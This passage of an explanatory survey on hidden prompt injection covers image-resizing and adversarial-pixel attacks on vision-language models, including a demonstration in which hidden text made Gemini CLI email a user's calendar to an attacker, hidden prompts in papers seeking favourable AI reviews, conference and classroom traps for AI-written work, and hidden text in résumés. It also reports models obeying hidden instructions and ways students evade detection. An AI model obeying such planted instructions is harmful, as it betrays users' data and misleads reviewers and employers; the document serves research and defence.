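- Vertex AI Studio, Google's site for developers, running a Gemini model;
- Gemini's website;
- Gemini's programming interface, through a separate command-line program;
- Google Assistant on an Android phone;
- Genspark, an AI agent from another company.

The researchers say the weakness extends far beyond this list, but they name no other products and give no success rates. Vertex AI Studio made the attack harder to notice because it kept displaying the full-size image after sending the model the small one.

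### The calendar test

The most serious demonstration was on Gemini CLI. The researchers connected it to Zapier, a service that links online applications, through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for giving models access to tools. They used Zapier's default configuration, which marked the connection as trusted in Gemini CLI's settings, so Gemini CLI would run any Zapier tool without asking the user.

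In the demonstration, the user uploaded an image that looked harmless, and Gemini CLI did not show a preview of the smaller version. Text that appeared in the smaller version made the model use Zapier to read the user's Google Calendar and email the data to the attacker, without any further confirmation from the user.

AllMind AI's *Honey, I shrunk the image and now I'm pwned*, a news summary for investors, reports that Google acknowledged the research but did not consider it a vulnerability in the product's default, secure configuration. Google reasoned that the attack works only if a user has overridden the default safety settings.

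Trail of Bits and Google seem to mean different defaults. Trail of Bits followed the default set-up for Zapier, while Google was defending the default set-up of its own program, which asks before using a tool. Google has a fair point about the theft of the calendar data, since a confirmation request would have given the user a chance to stop it. But hidden text reaches the model regardless of that setting, and it also did so on Gemini's website and in Google Assistant.

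The Black Hat Europe talk *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems* (2025) again named Gemini, Vertex AI, Google Assistant and Genspark as targets. Its abstract extends the idea to other automatic conversions, such as changes to audio files and dithering, which imitates missing colours with patterns of dots. The abstract does not mention a fix by Google or a repeat of the August tests.

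Zeeshan and Satti's later experiment on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash is poor evidence about whether the products are still vulnerable. Their program altered an image, checked the model's response and adjusted the image again, for up to 50 rounds. Their results section gives success rates of 87% and 91% for two versions of the program, but their abstract gives 84.5%. The tests used only 20 images. The researchers compared several resizing methods, and they describe a step that shrinks the image before the model receives it, so they probably did the shrinking themselves. The program started from random noise, not from a picture of text. They judged it largely by whether the model's classification or decision changed, but a model can misclassify a noisy picture without having read any instruction.

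### How far the picture has to shrink

Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, report success rates, which Trail of Bits did not, though for a different kind of image. They had an image generator draw new scenes rather than altering selected pixels in an existing photograph. The scenes were busy, such as woven fabric, dense leaves or reptile scales, and their large areas of light and dark followed the shapes of hidden words. The texture distracts from the words at full size, but shrinking the image removes the texture and leaves the words.

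The researchers used an open model, Qwen2.5-VL, to check each generated picture at 512 × 512 pixels and again at 64 × 64. They kept the pictures in which the model detected the hidden words only at the smaller size, trained the generator further on those, and repeated the process. They then made 300 test pictures and prompted four commercial models to describe each picture and any text in it. An attack counted as successful if a model's description included the hidden words for the small version but not for the original.

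| Model | Shrunk to 64 × 64 | Shrunk to 128 × 128 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 62.7% | 17.7% |
| GPT-4o | 60.3% | 15.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.7% | 30.7% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 54.3% | 7.0% |
| Average | 58.8% | 17.7% |

The average fell to 6.9% at 224 × 224 and 5.6% at 336 × 336. Some of the remainder may be due to chance, because a model given nearly the same picture twice may detect the words only once. An existing generator for disguising patterns in pictures reached 41.1% at the smallest size without the extra training, so that training accounts for less than a third of the final rate.

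These figures measure whether a model reads the hidden words, not whether it follows them. They also provide little evidence about whether people would notice the words, and Zhao and colleagues explicitly avoid claiming that a person would miss them. Someone who steps back from the screen or squints might see the words, because doing so removes the fine texture much as resizing does.

The researchers shrank the images themselves and call the reduction to 64 × 64 a stress test, because they don't assume that commercial systems shrink images that far. In practice the attack may depend more on the ratio of the reduction than on the final size. A system that shrinks a 4,096-pixel image to 512 pixels makes the same eightfold reduction and leaves far more room for text. All the test images started at 512 × 512, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

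Zhao and colleagues also put the pictures on web pages visited by two AI agents. The share of cases in which the agent mentioned a hidden instruction rose from 37.3% with baseline pictures to 67.7% for Gemini-3-Flash, and from 12.7% to 30.3% for GPT-4o. The share in which the agent took an action that served the attacker rose much less, from 2.3% to 4.0% for Gemini and from 1.7% to 3.7% for GPT-4o. If each rate covers all 300 test cases, those are increases from 7 cases to 12 and from 5 to 11, which could easily be chance.

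### Pixels that steer a model without words

Unlike resizing attacks, which reveal readable text in the smaller image, attacks that use optimised pixel changes never produce text a person could read. The technique comes from research on adversarial examples, in which small calculated changes to a photograph make a classifier mislabel it. In 2023 Bagdasaryan and colleagues applied it to prompt injection in *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs*. They altered images and audio recordings so that a model asked about them would produce the attacker's text or follow the attacker's instruction later in the conversation. They demonstrated this on open models, whose internal calculations they could inspect.

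*A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models with Image-Only Perturbation* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that alters only the picture but is meant to change how a model interprets both the picture and the user's question. In one test, the attacker wanted the model to behave as though the user had supplied a photograph of a sheep and asked "What is the animal in the picture?", when the real picture and question were about something else.

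Their program, CrossMPI, adjusts the pixels step by step to reduce a total error, or loss:

total loss = output loss + α × internal loss + β × fine-detail penalty

The output loss falls as the attacker's chosen answer becomes more likely. The internal loss measures the gap between the model's internal state when given the altered picture and its state when actually given the attacker's question and picture. The fine-detail penalty discourages grainy noise, which people may notice and which tends to work on only one model. The numbers α and β weight the last two terms. The program averages the loss over the original picture and five variations (scaled, rotated, blurred, brightened or darkened, and with added noise) so that the attack is more likely to survive ordinary processing.

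The changes averaged at most 16 on the 0–255 scale. The program allowed larger changes on and around the main object than in the background.

The researchers calculated the internal loss in the model's middle layers, where they found that the model combines the picture with the question. The choice of layers made little difference. On one target, the attack succeeded in 90.2% of cases with the middle layers, 89.2% with the early layers and 87.3% with the last layers.

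To test transfer, they optimised pictures on one open model and tried them on another. The table gives the success rates for three collections of pictures, using the source model that worked best for each target.

| Target model | Everyday scenes (COCO) | Single objects (ImageNet) | Pictures containing text (TextVQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 96.1% | 93.2% | 81.4% |
| BLIVA | 91.2% | 94.2% | 88.2% |
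| InstructBLIP | 90.6% | 94.2% | 82.4% |
| MiniGPT-4 (Vicuna) | 90.2% | 69.9% | 51.8% |
| MiniGPT-4 (Llama 2) | 28.4% | 27.2% | 52.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 12.8% | 29.4% | 20.6% |

The overall average of 66.4% combines an average of 75% across the first five targets with 21% on Qwen2.5-VL, the newest. Qwen2.5-VL's rate was low even though the researchers optimised the pictures used against it on its direct predecessor, Qwen2-VL. BLIVA, InstructBLIP and both versions of MiniGPT-4 reuse image-processing parts from BLIP-2, so the high rates mostly show transfer between closely related models. On ImageNet, an older attack reached 56.4% against Qwen2.5-VL, a higher rate than CrossMPI's.

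Choosing the best source for each target also makes the attack look more effective, because an attacker would have to test several versions on the target to know which one works best. The number of pictures is also uncertain. Yang and colleagues say they sampled 500 from each collection, but a rate such as 96.08% can't come from 500 pictures.

A successful attack in these tests also did much less than the one on Gemini CLI. The model gave an answer such as "sheep", "cat" or "phone", but didn't use a tool or follow a command with several parts. The answer "sheep" also doesn't prove that the model misunderstood the question, since it may have ignored the question and named what the altered pixels suggested.

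#### How different the altered pictures look

Yang and colleagues measured visual change with two standard image-similarity scores. SSIM, which is 1 for identical pictures, compares local patterns of brightness and contrast. LPIPS, which is 0 for identical pictures, uses a neural network to estimate how different two pictures would look to a person. On the COCO pictures, CrossMPI scored 0.73 on SSIM and 0.18 on LPIPS. Three earlier attacks based on optimised noise changed the pictures more, scoring 0.51 to 0.59 on SSIM and 0.70 to 0.86 on LPIPS. One left visible sheep-like patterns.

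The attack that writes its instruction as visible text scored best, with 0.99 on SSIM and 0.01 on LPIPS. A line of text changes only a small part of a picture, so it barely affects the scores, although a person would spot it at once. The scores are useful for comparing kinds of noise, but they can't show that people would overlook the noise. To support their claim that the changes are imperceptible, the researchers offer these scores and example pictures, but no test with observers.

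### What the attacker needs to know

An attacker who relies on resizing must know the product's resizing method, the library that performs it and the size of the final image. The attacker can learn much of this without inside access by submitting test patterns. The attacker needs to know almost nothing about the model, because any model that reads text in pictures can read the message once resizing reveals it. Zhao and colleagues selected training pictures using only Qwen2.5-VL, and the resulting attack worked about as well on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as on a newer Qwen model.

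Such an attack transfers less easily between products. A picture that Anamorpher makes for one resizer may show nothing when another resizes it, or after a software update. The textured scenes depend less on the exact method because their words are in large shapes rather than selected pixels. In a separate test by Zhao and colleagues on an open model, the attack succeeded in 67% of cases when the software averaged whole areas of the picture and 68% without that precaution.

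To optimise an image's pixels, an attacker needs knowledge of the target model or of a similar open model. Lukas Aichberger, who led a study of altered images that steer AI agents, told Scientific American that his team needed access to the language model inside the agent to design the attack. Agents built on open models are therefore the most exposed. The CrossMPI attack also depends on the attacker knowing the user's exact question, which is realistic for a service that asks the same question about every upload but much less so for a private conversation.

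Evidence of transfer to commercial models is weak. Yang and colleagues tested only open models. Chen and colleagues tried transferred attacks on commercial models, but these seldom worked.

Ordinary image processing can also stop an optimised picture from working. JPEG compression reduced CrossMPI's success on the Vicuna version of MiniGPT-4 from 90% to 6%, and random resizing with added borders reduced it to 5%, although the program had prepared the pictures for changes in scale. Many websites compress or resize uploads automatically, which could disable such an attack unintentionally.

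Optimised pixels do have one advantage for an attacker, because a preview of a CrossMPI picture would show no words, whereas a user who saw the shrunken image from the calendar test could have read the instruction.

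## Hidden prompts in academic papers and coursework

The attacks on images came from researchers testing AI systems. Hiding text in a document is much simpler, and some academics have done it to get better reviews of their own papers. In peer review, a journal or conference asks other researchers to judge a submitted paper, and some reviewers now give the PDF to a chatbot and let it write the review. In *Detecting LLM-generated peer reviews*, Rao, Kumar and colleagues cite an estimate that AI helped with at least 15.8% of the reviews for ICLR 2024, a major AI conference.

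On 1 July 2025, Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* (2025) reported that authors had hidden prompts for chatbots in 17 papers on arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review. The lead authors came from 14 institutions in eight countries, including Waseda University in Japan, KAIST in South Korea and Columbia University in the United States. Most of the papers were in computer science. The prompts were one to three sentences long, in white or tiny type.

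Ten days later the journal Nature published its own count of 18 papers, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers*. Nature listed 44 institutions in 11 countries. Nikkei had counted only the institutions of lead authors, while Nature seems to have included those of their co-authors, so the higher institution count doesn't mean the practice had suddenly spread.

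Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, also found 18 papers and sorted their prompts into four types. Ten papers contained instructions to write a positive review, in some cases without mentioning any weaknesses. Three contained instructions to recommend acceptance, and two contained both. The other three contained an outline for the whole review, with four major strengths to praise and four trivial weaknesses to mention, such as minor formatting problems in the figures.

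Seven of the papers used exactly the same words, so their authors probably copied the prompt from each other or from a common source. Smithsonian magazine, citing Nature, says the trend may have started with a November 2024 social media post. In it, Jonathan Lorraine, a research scientist at Nvidia, suggested that authors getting harsh reviews from language models could hide guidance for the models in their papers.

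Lin found the papers by searching arXiv for phrases that such prompts were likely to contain, so he would have missed any with unusual wording. He ran the same searches on four other preprint sites, which cover medicine, biology, psychology and the social sciences, and found nothing. He also found no hidden prompts in published, peer-reviewed papers.

### The defence that the prompts were traps

A KAIST associate professor who co-authored one of the papers told Nikkei Asia that adding the prompt was inappropriate. The paper was due to be presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), but its authors decided to withdraw it. KAIST said it had not known about the prompts and would draw up guidelines on using AI.

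A Waseda professor defended hiding prompts in papers as a counter to "lazy reviewers" who use AI. The professor argued that many conferences ban AI reviewing and that normally only an AI would read the hidden text, so the prompts acted as a check on reviewers who broke the rules.

Lin replies that someone setting a real trap would not ask for praise. They could ask for something neutral or absurd, such as a review of a different paper, which would expose the reviewer without helping the author. All 18 papers instead contained prompts asking for favourable treatment. He adds that authors who hide such prompts may get a better review if nobody notices and can claim they were running a test if somebody does.

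Praise would also make a poor trap because honest reviewers write positive reviews too, so an author couldn't tell whether the prompt had caused one. The detailed outlines are a partial exception, since a review that repeated all eight points would be easy to recognise, but those outlines would also have helped the author most.

Some academics sympathised with the authors for a different reason. Timothée Poisot, a biologist at the University of Montreal, told The Register that reviewers who used AI weren't playing fairly, so authors were trying to game the system in return. He had once received a review that contained a chatbot's offer of a "revised version" of the text. Poisot was describing retaliation rather than a test, so Lin's point about neutral wording doesn't apply to his argument.

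ICML's *Publication Ethics* compares hidden prompts to bribery. An author who offers a reviewer a bribe is guilty of misconduct even though the reviewer isn't allowed to accept it. ICML therefore treats a hidden prompt as misconduct if the author intends it to win a favourable review, but accepts hidden prompts meant to detect AI use. The organisers found a handful of prompts seeking favourable reviews among the papers accepted for the 2025 conference. They let the papers stay because the conference was about a week away and the authors had probably booked their travel, but reported the cases to ICML's board and oversight committee. ICLR's policy for 2026 also classifies hidden instructions to language models as research misconduct, as Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) note in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*.

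The trap defence also depends on the reviewer having broken a rule, but journals have different rules. Lin cites a survey of 100 leading medical journals in which 46% banned AI in peer review, 32% allowed it under certain conditions and 22% gave no guidance. Where a journal permits some AI assistance, a hidden prompt could distort the work of a reviewer who has done nothing wrong.

### How well the prompts work

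Lin did not measure how often the prompts worked. In a brief test, they made no difference when he explicitly asked the chatbot for criticism. Several later experiments used more neutral requests, and hidden prompts easily influenced most of the models tested.

Torrielli, Locci and colleagues (2026), in *How to get your paper accepted by an AI reviewer*, ran 5,600 controlled tests. They hid instructions in several ways in papers from ICLR and NeurIPS, another large AI conference, and gave the papers to ChatGPT and Gemini. ChatGPT followed the instructions in 78% of cases and Gemini in 86%. Instructions near the beginning of a paper consistently had more influence than later ones. Smithsonian magazine describes one real prompt at the end of an abstract and another in a results section, and by that measure the first was better placed.

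All the papers in the experiment dated from before November 2022, so few authors could have used a capable chatbot to help write them. However, the papers, and possibly their public reviews, may have been in the models' training data. The percentages count instructions followed, not papers recommended for acceptance.

#### Simulated medical reviews

Choi, Jun and colleagues (2026) measured AI reviewers' recommendations directly in *Invisible Text Injection and Peer Review by AI Models*, published in JAMA Network Open. They used four versions of one urology paper, one without deliberate flaws and three with flaws in the methods, results or discussion. They hid a white-text sentence that called the article excellent and recommended accepting it without revision. Three small models (Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o mini) reviewed each version 30 times under each set of conditions.

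With a neutral request for a review, the hidden text raised acceptance recommendations from 0% to nearly 100% in all three models. Gemini's average score rose from 2.5 to the maximum of 5, GPT-4o mini's from 3.1 to 4.9, and Claude's from 4 to almost 5. The share of reviews that found every planted flaw fell from 18.9% to 8.5%.

Claude and Gemini still recommended acceptance every time, even when a stricter request encouraged criticism. GPT-4o mini almost never recommended acceptance, but it asked for only minor revisions to every manuscript and gave higher scores than it did without the hidden text. An earlier preprint of the study, *Invisible Text Injection*, includes a third request, to reject the paper. With that request, the hidden sentence had no significant effect on the scores, which fits Lin's experience, although the models still missed more flaws when it was present.

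The jump from 0% to nearly 100% overstates the practical effect. Suggesting minor revisions apparently didn't count as recommending acceptance, so even the version without planted flaws started at zero. The models responded consistently to this one paper across 30 repetitions, but that is little evidence of how they would treat other papers.

In *Susceptibility of large language models to hidden nudge injection*, Tomazini, Bianchini and colleagues (2026) asked four chatbots whether to accept or reject each of 180 real manuscripts on cardiology and critical care. They then added white text that argued for the opposite decision and asked again, first without and then with a warning to disregard any recommendation inside the manuscript. Across all four models, the hidden text reversed 84.4% of the original recommendations without the warning and 76.8% with it. The researchers conclude that warning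 a model makes no meaningful difference.

That conclusion depends on combining two different cases. The chatbots had initially accepted 82% to 98% of the manuscripts, so most of the tests used hidden text to push for rejection, which no author would request. The table shows the two cases separately.

| Model | Rejection changed to acceptance | With a warning | Acceptance changed to rejection | With a warning |
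|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 177 of 177 | 177 of 177 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15 of 15 | 9 of 15 | 161 of 165 | 145 of 165 |
| GPT-4 | 25 of 27 | 17 of 27 | 124 of 153 | 133 of 153 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15 of 32 | 3 of 32 | 88 of 148 | 67 of 148 |
| Total | 58 of 77 | 31 of 77 | 550 of 643 | 522 of 643 |

Prompts that asked for acceptance, the kind found on arXiv, succeeded in 75% of cases without a warning and 40% with one. The warning helped especially with Claude. These rates may overstate the prompts' effect, because the researchers did not ask the chatbots to review the unaltered manuscripts a second time. DeepSeek accepted almost everything, so it might have accepted its three rejected manuscripts on a second attempt even without a hidden prompt.

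Models sometimes followed the hidden text even when they detected it. When warned, DeepSeek reported the text in 61% of manuscripts but changed its recommendation in 99%. Claude identified the text in 19 manuscripts without a warning and refused to review them, citing ethical violations.

#### Newer models and real decisions

Those medical studies used older models. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* tested 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, on 898 papers from ICLR and NeurIPS. The researchers used a font that displayed a harmless copyright notice but produced an instruction when software extracted the text. Each model reviewed the original and altered versions of every paper. Among papers that a model had originally scored below 8 out of 10, the instruction raised a substantial share to 8 or above, though this share varied widely between model families.

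Models also differ in how highly they rate papers without hidden text. Llama 3.3 rated papers 1.5 to 2.4 points higher than human reviewers did, while GPT-5.4 rated papers from both ICLR conferences about half a point lower. An author may gain little from a hidden prompt if the model already gives high scores.

None of these experiments shows that a hidden prompt has changed a real decision. In *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*, a survey of 230 publications and institutional records, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) note that a higher score for the same paper shows that a model is easy to influence, but not that the conference would have accepted the paper. Conferences normally collect several reviews, which an editor or committee weighs.

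### Traps set by ICML

Conference organisers can use hidden prompts to detect reviews written by language models, which is the purpose the Waseda professor claimed. Rao and colleagues developed a method in which organisers hide text in the PDF sent to reviewers. The hidden text is an instruction for a language model to include particular words in its review, and the organisers then search the submitted reviews for those words. ICML 2026 used the method on every submission. Nihar Shah, a member of Rao's team, was the conference's scientific integrity chair.

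*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes ICML's two policies for reviewers. Policy A banned language models entirely, while Policy B let reviewers use them to understand papers and polish their reviews. The organisers assigned Policy A only to people who had chosen it or said they would accept either policy, and acted only against reviewers assigned to it.

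For each paper, the organisers drew two phrases at random from a list of 170,000 and hid an instruction to include both in the review. There are about 14.4 billion possible pairs:

170,000 × 169,999 ÷ 2 ≈ 14.4 billion

A reviewer might use a few phrases from the list by coincidence, but a false match would require the two drawn for that particular paper. A review with ten phrases from the list would contain 45 pairs, so the chance that one of them was the chosen pair would be 45 in 14.4 billion, or about 1 in 320 million. If every one of the roughly 80,000 reviews ICML received contained ten phrases from the list, the chance of even one false match would be about 1 in 4,000. For the Policy A reviews, the organisers calculated a probability of 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000.

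These odds come from the organisers' random draw, so they don't depend on assumptions about how people or machines write. ICML did not use general AI-text detectors, which do rely on such assumptions. The calculation accounts only for coincidence, so someone also read every flagged review to check that the reviewer hadn't simply mentioned the hidden instruction.

The search flagged 795 reviews by 506 people. ICML deleted those reviews and rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions. It also removed 51 people from the reviewer pool because more than half of their reviews had been flagged. The rejected papers belonged to 398 "reciprocal reviewers", each designated to review on behalf of a submission. The other 108 people were not reciprocal reviewers for any active submission. The organisers originally linked the 497 papers to all 506 reviewers in their post, but corrected it on 26 March.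 Since most papers in the field have several authors, the rejections must also have hurt co-authors who had nothing to do with the reviews.

The flagged reviews made up about 1% of the total, which is a minimum estimate of AI use. Agarwal and colleagues say the method catches only careless reviewers, who give a chatbot the PDF and copy its answer. In tests shortly before the submission deadline, most models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time, so models would sometimes have ignored it. Reviewers could also edit the phrases out, and the trap was publicly known for almost the entire review period. The total includes reviews under Policy B, which the organisers did not count as violations, so the rate among reviewers who had agreed to avoid AI must have been higher than 1%.

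### Objections at NeurIPS

NeurIPS 2026 adopted a similar trap after Shah shared the method with its organisers. Its reviewers may use chatbots for background research but may not upload the confidential papers to them. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that the hidden text contained instructions for models to use telltale phrases such as "This work addresses the central challenge".

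Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, objected that a trap treats reviewers as suspects and damages the trust that reviewing depends on. Some of the hidden prompts also became visible when he converted PDFs to Word documents for reviewing. When he first saw one, he assumed that the paper's authors had inserted it and initially rejected the paper. He withdrew his objection to the paper after finding a prompt in a second one and reading a discussion on Reddit, but he worries that other reviewers may have rejected papers for the same reason.

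This is a serious risk because conferences have taught reviewers to regard hidden prompts as misconduct. A reviewer who finds one may not check whether it asks for praise or for a telltale phrase. The NeurIPS committee told The Transmitter that it was telling everyone who reported a prompt not to penalise the paper. Reviewers who mark a paper down without contacting the committee don't get that instruction.

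Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, found the same prompt in all four papers she was reviewing, and in the organisers' copy of her own paper. She called the approach a "poor mechanism" that might catch some bad reviews but wouldn't solve the larger problems with peer review. If NeurIPS used the same phrases in every paper, the calculation for ICML doesn't apply, because its tiny error rate depends on drawing a different random pair each time. A person could also easily write another of the reported phrases, "The claims of the paper". The committee declined to discuss the prompts in detail, saying this would make them less effective, so outsiders can't check how it rules out innocent matches.

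Shah told The Transmitter that hidden prompts are feasible and that researchers had shown "overwhelming support" for the ICML trap because they were tired of reviews copied from chatbots. Neither he nor the critics offered a survey of reviewers. There is also little evidence about longer-term effects. Wang and colleagues found plenty of research on manipulation and new policies, but much less on how people change their behaviour once a policy is in place. Reviewers who know about the traps may stop using chatbots, or may remove the hidden text before using them.

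### Hidden prompts in assignments

Teachers used the same trick before conferences did. Lin describes assignments with instructions in white text to include the words "Frankenstein" and "banana" in an essay. Students who write their own essays have no reason to include these words, but those who paste the whole assignment into a chatbot may submit an essay containing them without noticing.

The Hungarian news site Infostart, citing TechSpot, describes a case at Alcorn State University in Mississippi. Jason Gibson, a history professor, set an online midterm question about the social and economic effects of the Industrial Revolution. The question included an instruction in white text for AI systems to include something irrelevant about Madagascar. The reference appeared in the answers of 32 of his 35 students.

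So many references to Madagascar can't plausibly be a coincidence, but Infostart points out that this was not a controlled experiment and doesn't show that every student used the same model or had the same intention. It also doesn't show that the other three students avoided AI. They may have noticed the odd reference and deleted it, or used a chatbot that ignored the instruction. White text can also mislead an honest student who uses a screen reader, which reads documents aloud for blind people and normally includes text whatever its colour. The student might take the request about Madagascar as part of the question.

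#### Seeding assignments with tag characters

Aiersilan, Yousefi and Pless (2026), in *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses*, describe a tool that hides the instruction in tag characters instead of white text. The default instruction is for the chatbot to begin its answer with a reminder to do one's own work and end it with a fixed signature. The teacher then searches the submitted answers for the signature. Both additions are visible, so the tool is aimed at students who copy the answer without reading it.

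The hidden text survived copying from Word, Google Docs, email and the main online teaching platforms. It also survived in PDFs, although most of the invisible characters in an earlier study did not. It was lost in posts on X and in some versions of Apple Notes.

The researchers gave each model four assignments, three times each. Gemini, Grok 4 Fast, Claude models up to version 4 and the older GPT-4 models added the signature every time. DeepSeek added it in fewer than half the trials, and GPT-5 and Meta's Llama models never did. The researchers believe that OpenAI removes the characters before they reach GPT-5.

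These ratings combine the researchers' own trials with published reports, some from 2024, and don't entirely match other evidence. FireTail's 2025 test suggested that Claude removed tag characters, and GPT-4o-mini almost never followed instructions hidden in them in *Reverse CAPTCHA*.

A suspicious student can defeat the trap without technical skill. Aiersilan and colleagues tested Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.6 Flash with several sentences that a student might type around the assignment. When the student told the model to ignore instructions inside the pasted text, the signature appeared in at most one of up to six trials per model. Asking the model to restate the assignment, then pasting the new version into a fresh conversation, removed the signature in all 18 trials.

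Students who only asked for a clean answer had less success. When they requested no introduction, reminder or closing signature, Grok still added the signature required by the hidden instruction in five of six trials, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in all six. Gemini 3.6 Flash followed the visible request every time.

Aiersilan and colleagues advise teachers to announce at the start of term that they may check whether submissions are students' own work, and to treat a match as a reason to talk to the student, not as proof of cheating. Students need to suspect a trap to get around it, and the announcement gives them a reason to. The researchers accept this because they expect the announcement to deter more cheating than the trap catches. They did not try the tool with a class, so they have not measured either effect.

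Newer assistants may make the trap obsolete. GPT-5.6 Sol didn't add the signature, probably because its chat product removes the characters. Claude Opus 5 received the hidden text but didn't follow it. It began its answer by telling the user that the message contained hidden instructions and summarising them, which would alert an unsuspecting student to the trap.

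## Hidden prompts in résumés, web pages and court filings

Job applications provide the best figures for how often people outside universities hide text in documents. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 196,682 résumés from the recruitment platform hireEZ. Of these, 83,277 came from a tool that matches applicants to jobs and dated from July 2024 to November 2025. The other 113,405 came from applicant tracking systems, which employers use to store and sort applications, and went back to July 2019.

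The researchers' program looked for text that a person couldn't see and used a language model to assess whether the applicant had hidden it to manipulate the screening. It flagged 993 résumés from the matching tool (1.19%) and 1,037 from the tracking systems (0.91%), for a total of 2,030 (about 1%).

### Mostly keywords, rarely instructions

More than 90% of the flagged résumés contained no instruction. The applicants had hidden lists of skills, descriptions of jobs, certificates, or requirements copied from the advert. Explicit instructions appeared in 9.5% of the flagged résumés from the matching tool and 4.3% of those from the tracking systems, which gives a total of about 139:

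(993 × 0.095) + (1,037 × 0.043) ≈ 94 + 45 = 139

That is 0.07% of all the résumés, or about one in 1,400. Zhang and colleagues also count hidden keywords as prompt injection, but a list of programming languages contains no instructions for a model and may even be true. It works like the hidden search terms on early web pages.

About 60% of the instructions combined several techniques, such as telling the model to disregard its earlier instructions and then to recommend the candidate. Another 28% or so were simple requests, some of them just to be hired. The researchers found none of the machine-optimised text that academic studies often test.

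The researchers suggest that applicants prefer hiding keywords because screening software often sorts a résumé into fields and matches skills against the advert before a language model evaluates it. A hidden skill could survive this sorting, while a request to be hired might be discarded. This is plausible, but the researchers didn't ask applicants why they hid the text or test what the software kept.

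The 1% figure is less certain than the size of the collection suggests. A manual check indicated that about 86% of the program's detections were correct, which would reduce the 2,030 résumés to about 1,750, or 0.9%. The program may also have missed some. Reviewers found no hidden text in 100 résumés that had passed two separate detectors, but by the rule of three, up to 3% of such résumés could still contain it. The 100 came from a group of 61,151, so as many as 1,800 could have gone undetected, more than twice the 793 that the program flagged in the same batch. Zhang and colleagues call their estimate a conservative lower bound, which accounts for missed cases but not false alarms.

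### A peak in 2024

According to the paper's abstract, hidden text has become noticeably more common over the past one to two years, but the detailed results show a peak followed by a decline. In the tracking systems, the flagged share stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% from late 2019 to late 2023, rose to about 1.2% in both halves of 2024, and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. In the matching tool, it fell from about 1.5% in mid-2024 to about 1.0% in late 2025.

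The researchers estimate that the number of such résumés still grew for the matching tool, because total applications grew faster than the share of these résumés fell. An employer may therefore receive more of them even though each applicant is less likely to send one.

The early figures also show that much of this behaviour has little to do with language models. Applicants hid keywords at nearly the same rate in 2019 as in late 2025, and in 2019 the likely target was ordinary keyword search. Zhang and colleagues attribute the peak to publicity about prompt injection and the decline to applicants' fear of being caught, but they tested neither explanation.

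No profession or level of seniority accounts for most of the cases. The technology and media category had the most flagged résumés because it had the most applicants, but the share flagged was close to average. People with doctorates had the lowest rate, about 0.6%, but that figure is based on 12 flagged résumés across both collections.

The researchers did not test whether the hidden text changed any hiring outcome. They had no data on employers' decisions and chose not to try the attacks on live screening systems. One of the company's employees co-wrote the paper, and the company has a commercial interest in the subject because its products include the detectors. That interest would favour a high estimate of hidden text, but it doesn't explain why the researchers reported so few explicit instructions.

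### Moving up a ranking

Controlled experiments can measure how added text changes a model's judgement, though not how it affects who gets hired. In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked two models to rank ten invented candidates for an IT support job. They added one sentence to a candidate's résumé and compared the new ranking with the original. One version described the candidate as exceptionally well qualified. The other was an instruction to class the candidate as superior to all the rest, whatever the résumé contained.

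The researchers did not hide either sentence. They gave the models plain text, so the results should also apply to a hidden sentence that survives text extraction. The results don't cover a system that discards hidden text or reads résumés as images.

In some tests, all ten candidates had five years' experience. In others, half had five years' experience and half had ten. The table gives the average number of places the candidate gained and, in brackets, the share of trials in which the candidate moved up.

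| Candidate with the added sentence | DeepSeek-V3.2, description | DeepSeek-V3.2, instruction | GPT-4o-mini, description | GPT-4o-mini, instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of ten with equal experience | 4.2 (86%) | 4.1 (85%) | 0.6 (7%) | 2.4 (60%) |
| More experienced, mixed group | 1.5 (59%) | 2.0 (79%) | 0.1 (14%) | 1.0 (49%) |
| Less experienced, mixed group | 3.0 (41%) | 6.5 (93%) | 0.0 (7%) | 2.6 (46%) |

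DeepSeek's results are close to the maximum. Ten candidates have an average position of 5.5, so moving each to first place in turn would produce an average gain of 4.5 places. The candidate who was already first can't move up, which limits the success rate to 90%. In the mixed group, if the model normally ranked all the more experienced candidates above the others, the less experienced ones would start in eighth place on average. A gain of 6.5 places would then move them to between first and second on average.

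Baxi and colleagues conclude that added text is less effective on average when candidates differ in quality. That is true of the description, but not of the instruction when DeepSeek was the model. The instruction raised candidates by 4.2 places in the mixed group, averaged over both levels of experience, and by 4.1 places among equal candidates. The more experienced candidates gained only two places because they were already near the top.

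The advantage shrank as more candidates added the same sentence. With DeepSeek, it almost disappeared once about eight of the ten had added it. This is partly because one candidate can rise only if another falls, so if all ten use the sentence, their average gain must be zero.

Real applicants are far from that point. If the hireEZ rates applied to a job with 100 applicants, about one would have hidden some text, and there would be roughly a 7% chance that at least one had included an explicit instruction. An applicant who included one would probably be the only one doing so, which is when the trick worked best.

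The experiment used one job, short and nearly identical résumés, and two models. Real résumés differ in many more ways, and those differences could outweigh one sentence. Employers may also use the ranking only to decide whom a recruiter looks at first.

### Changing a candidate's label

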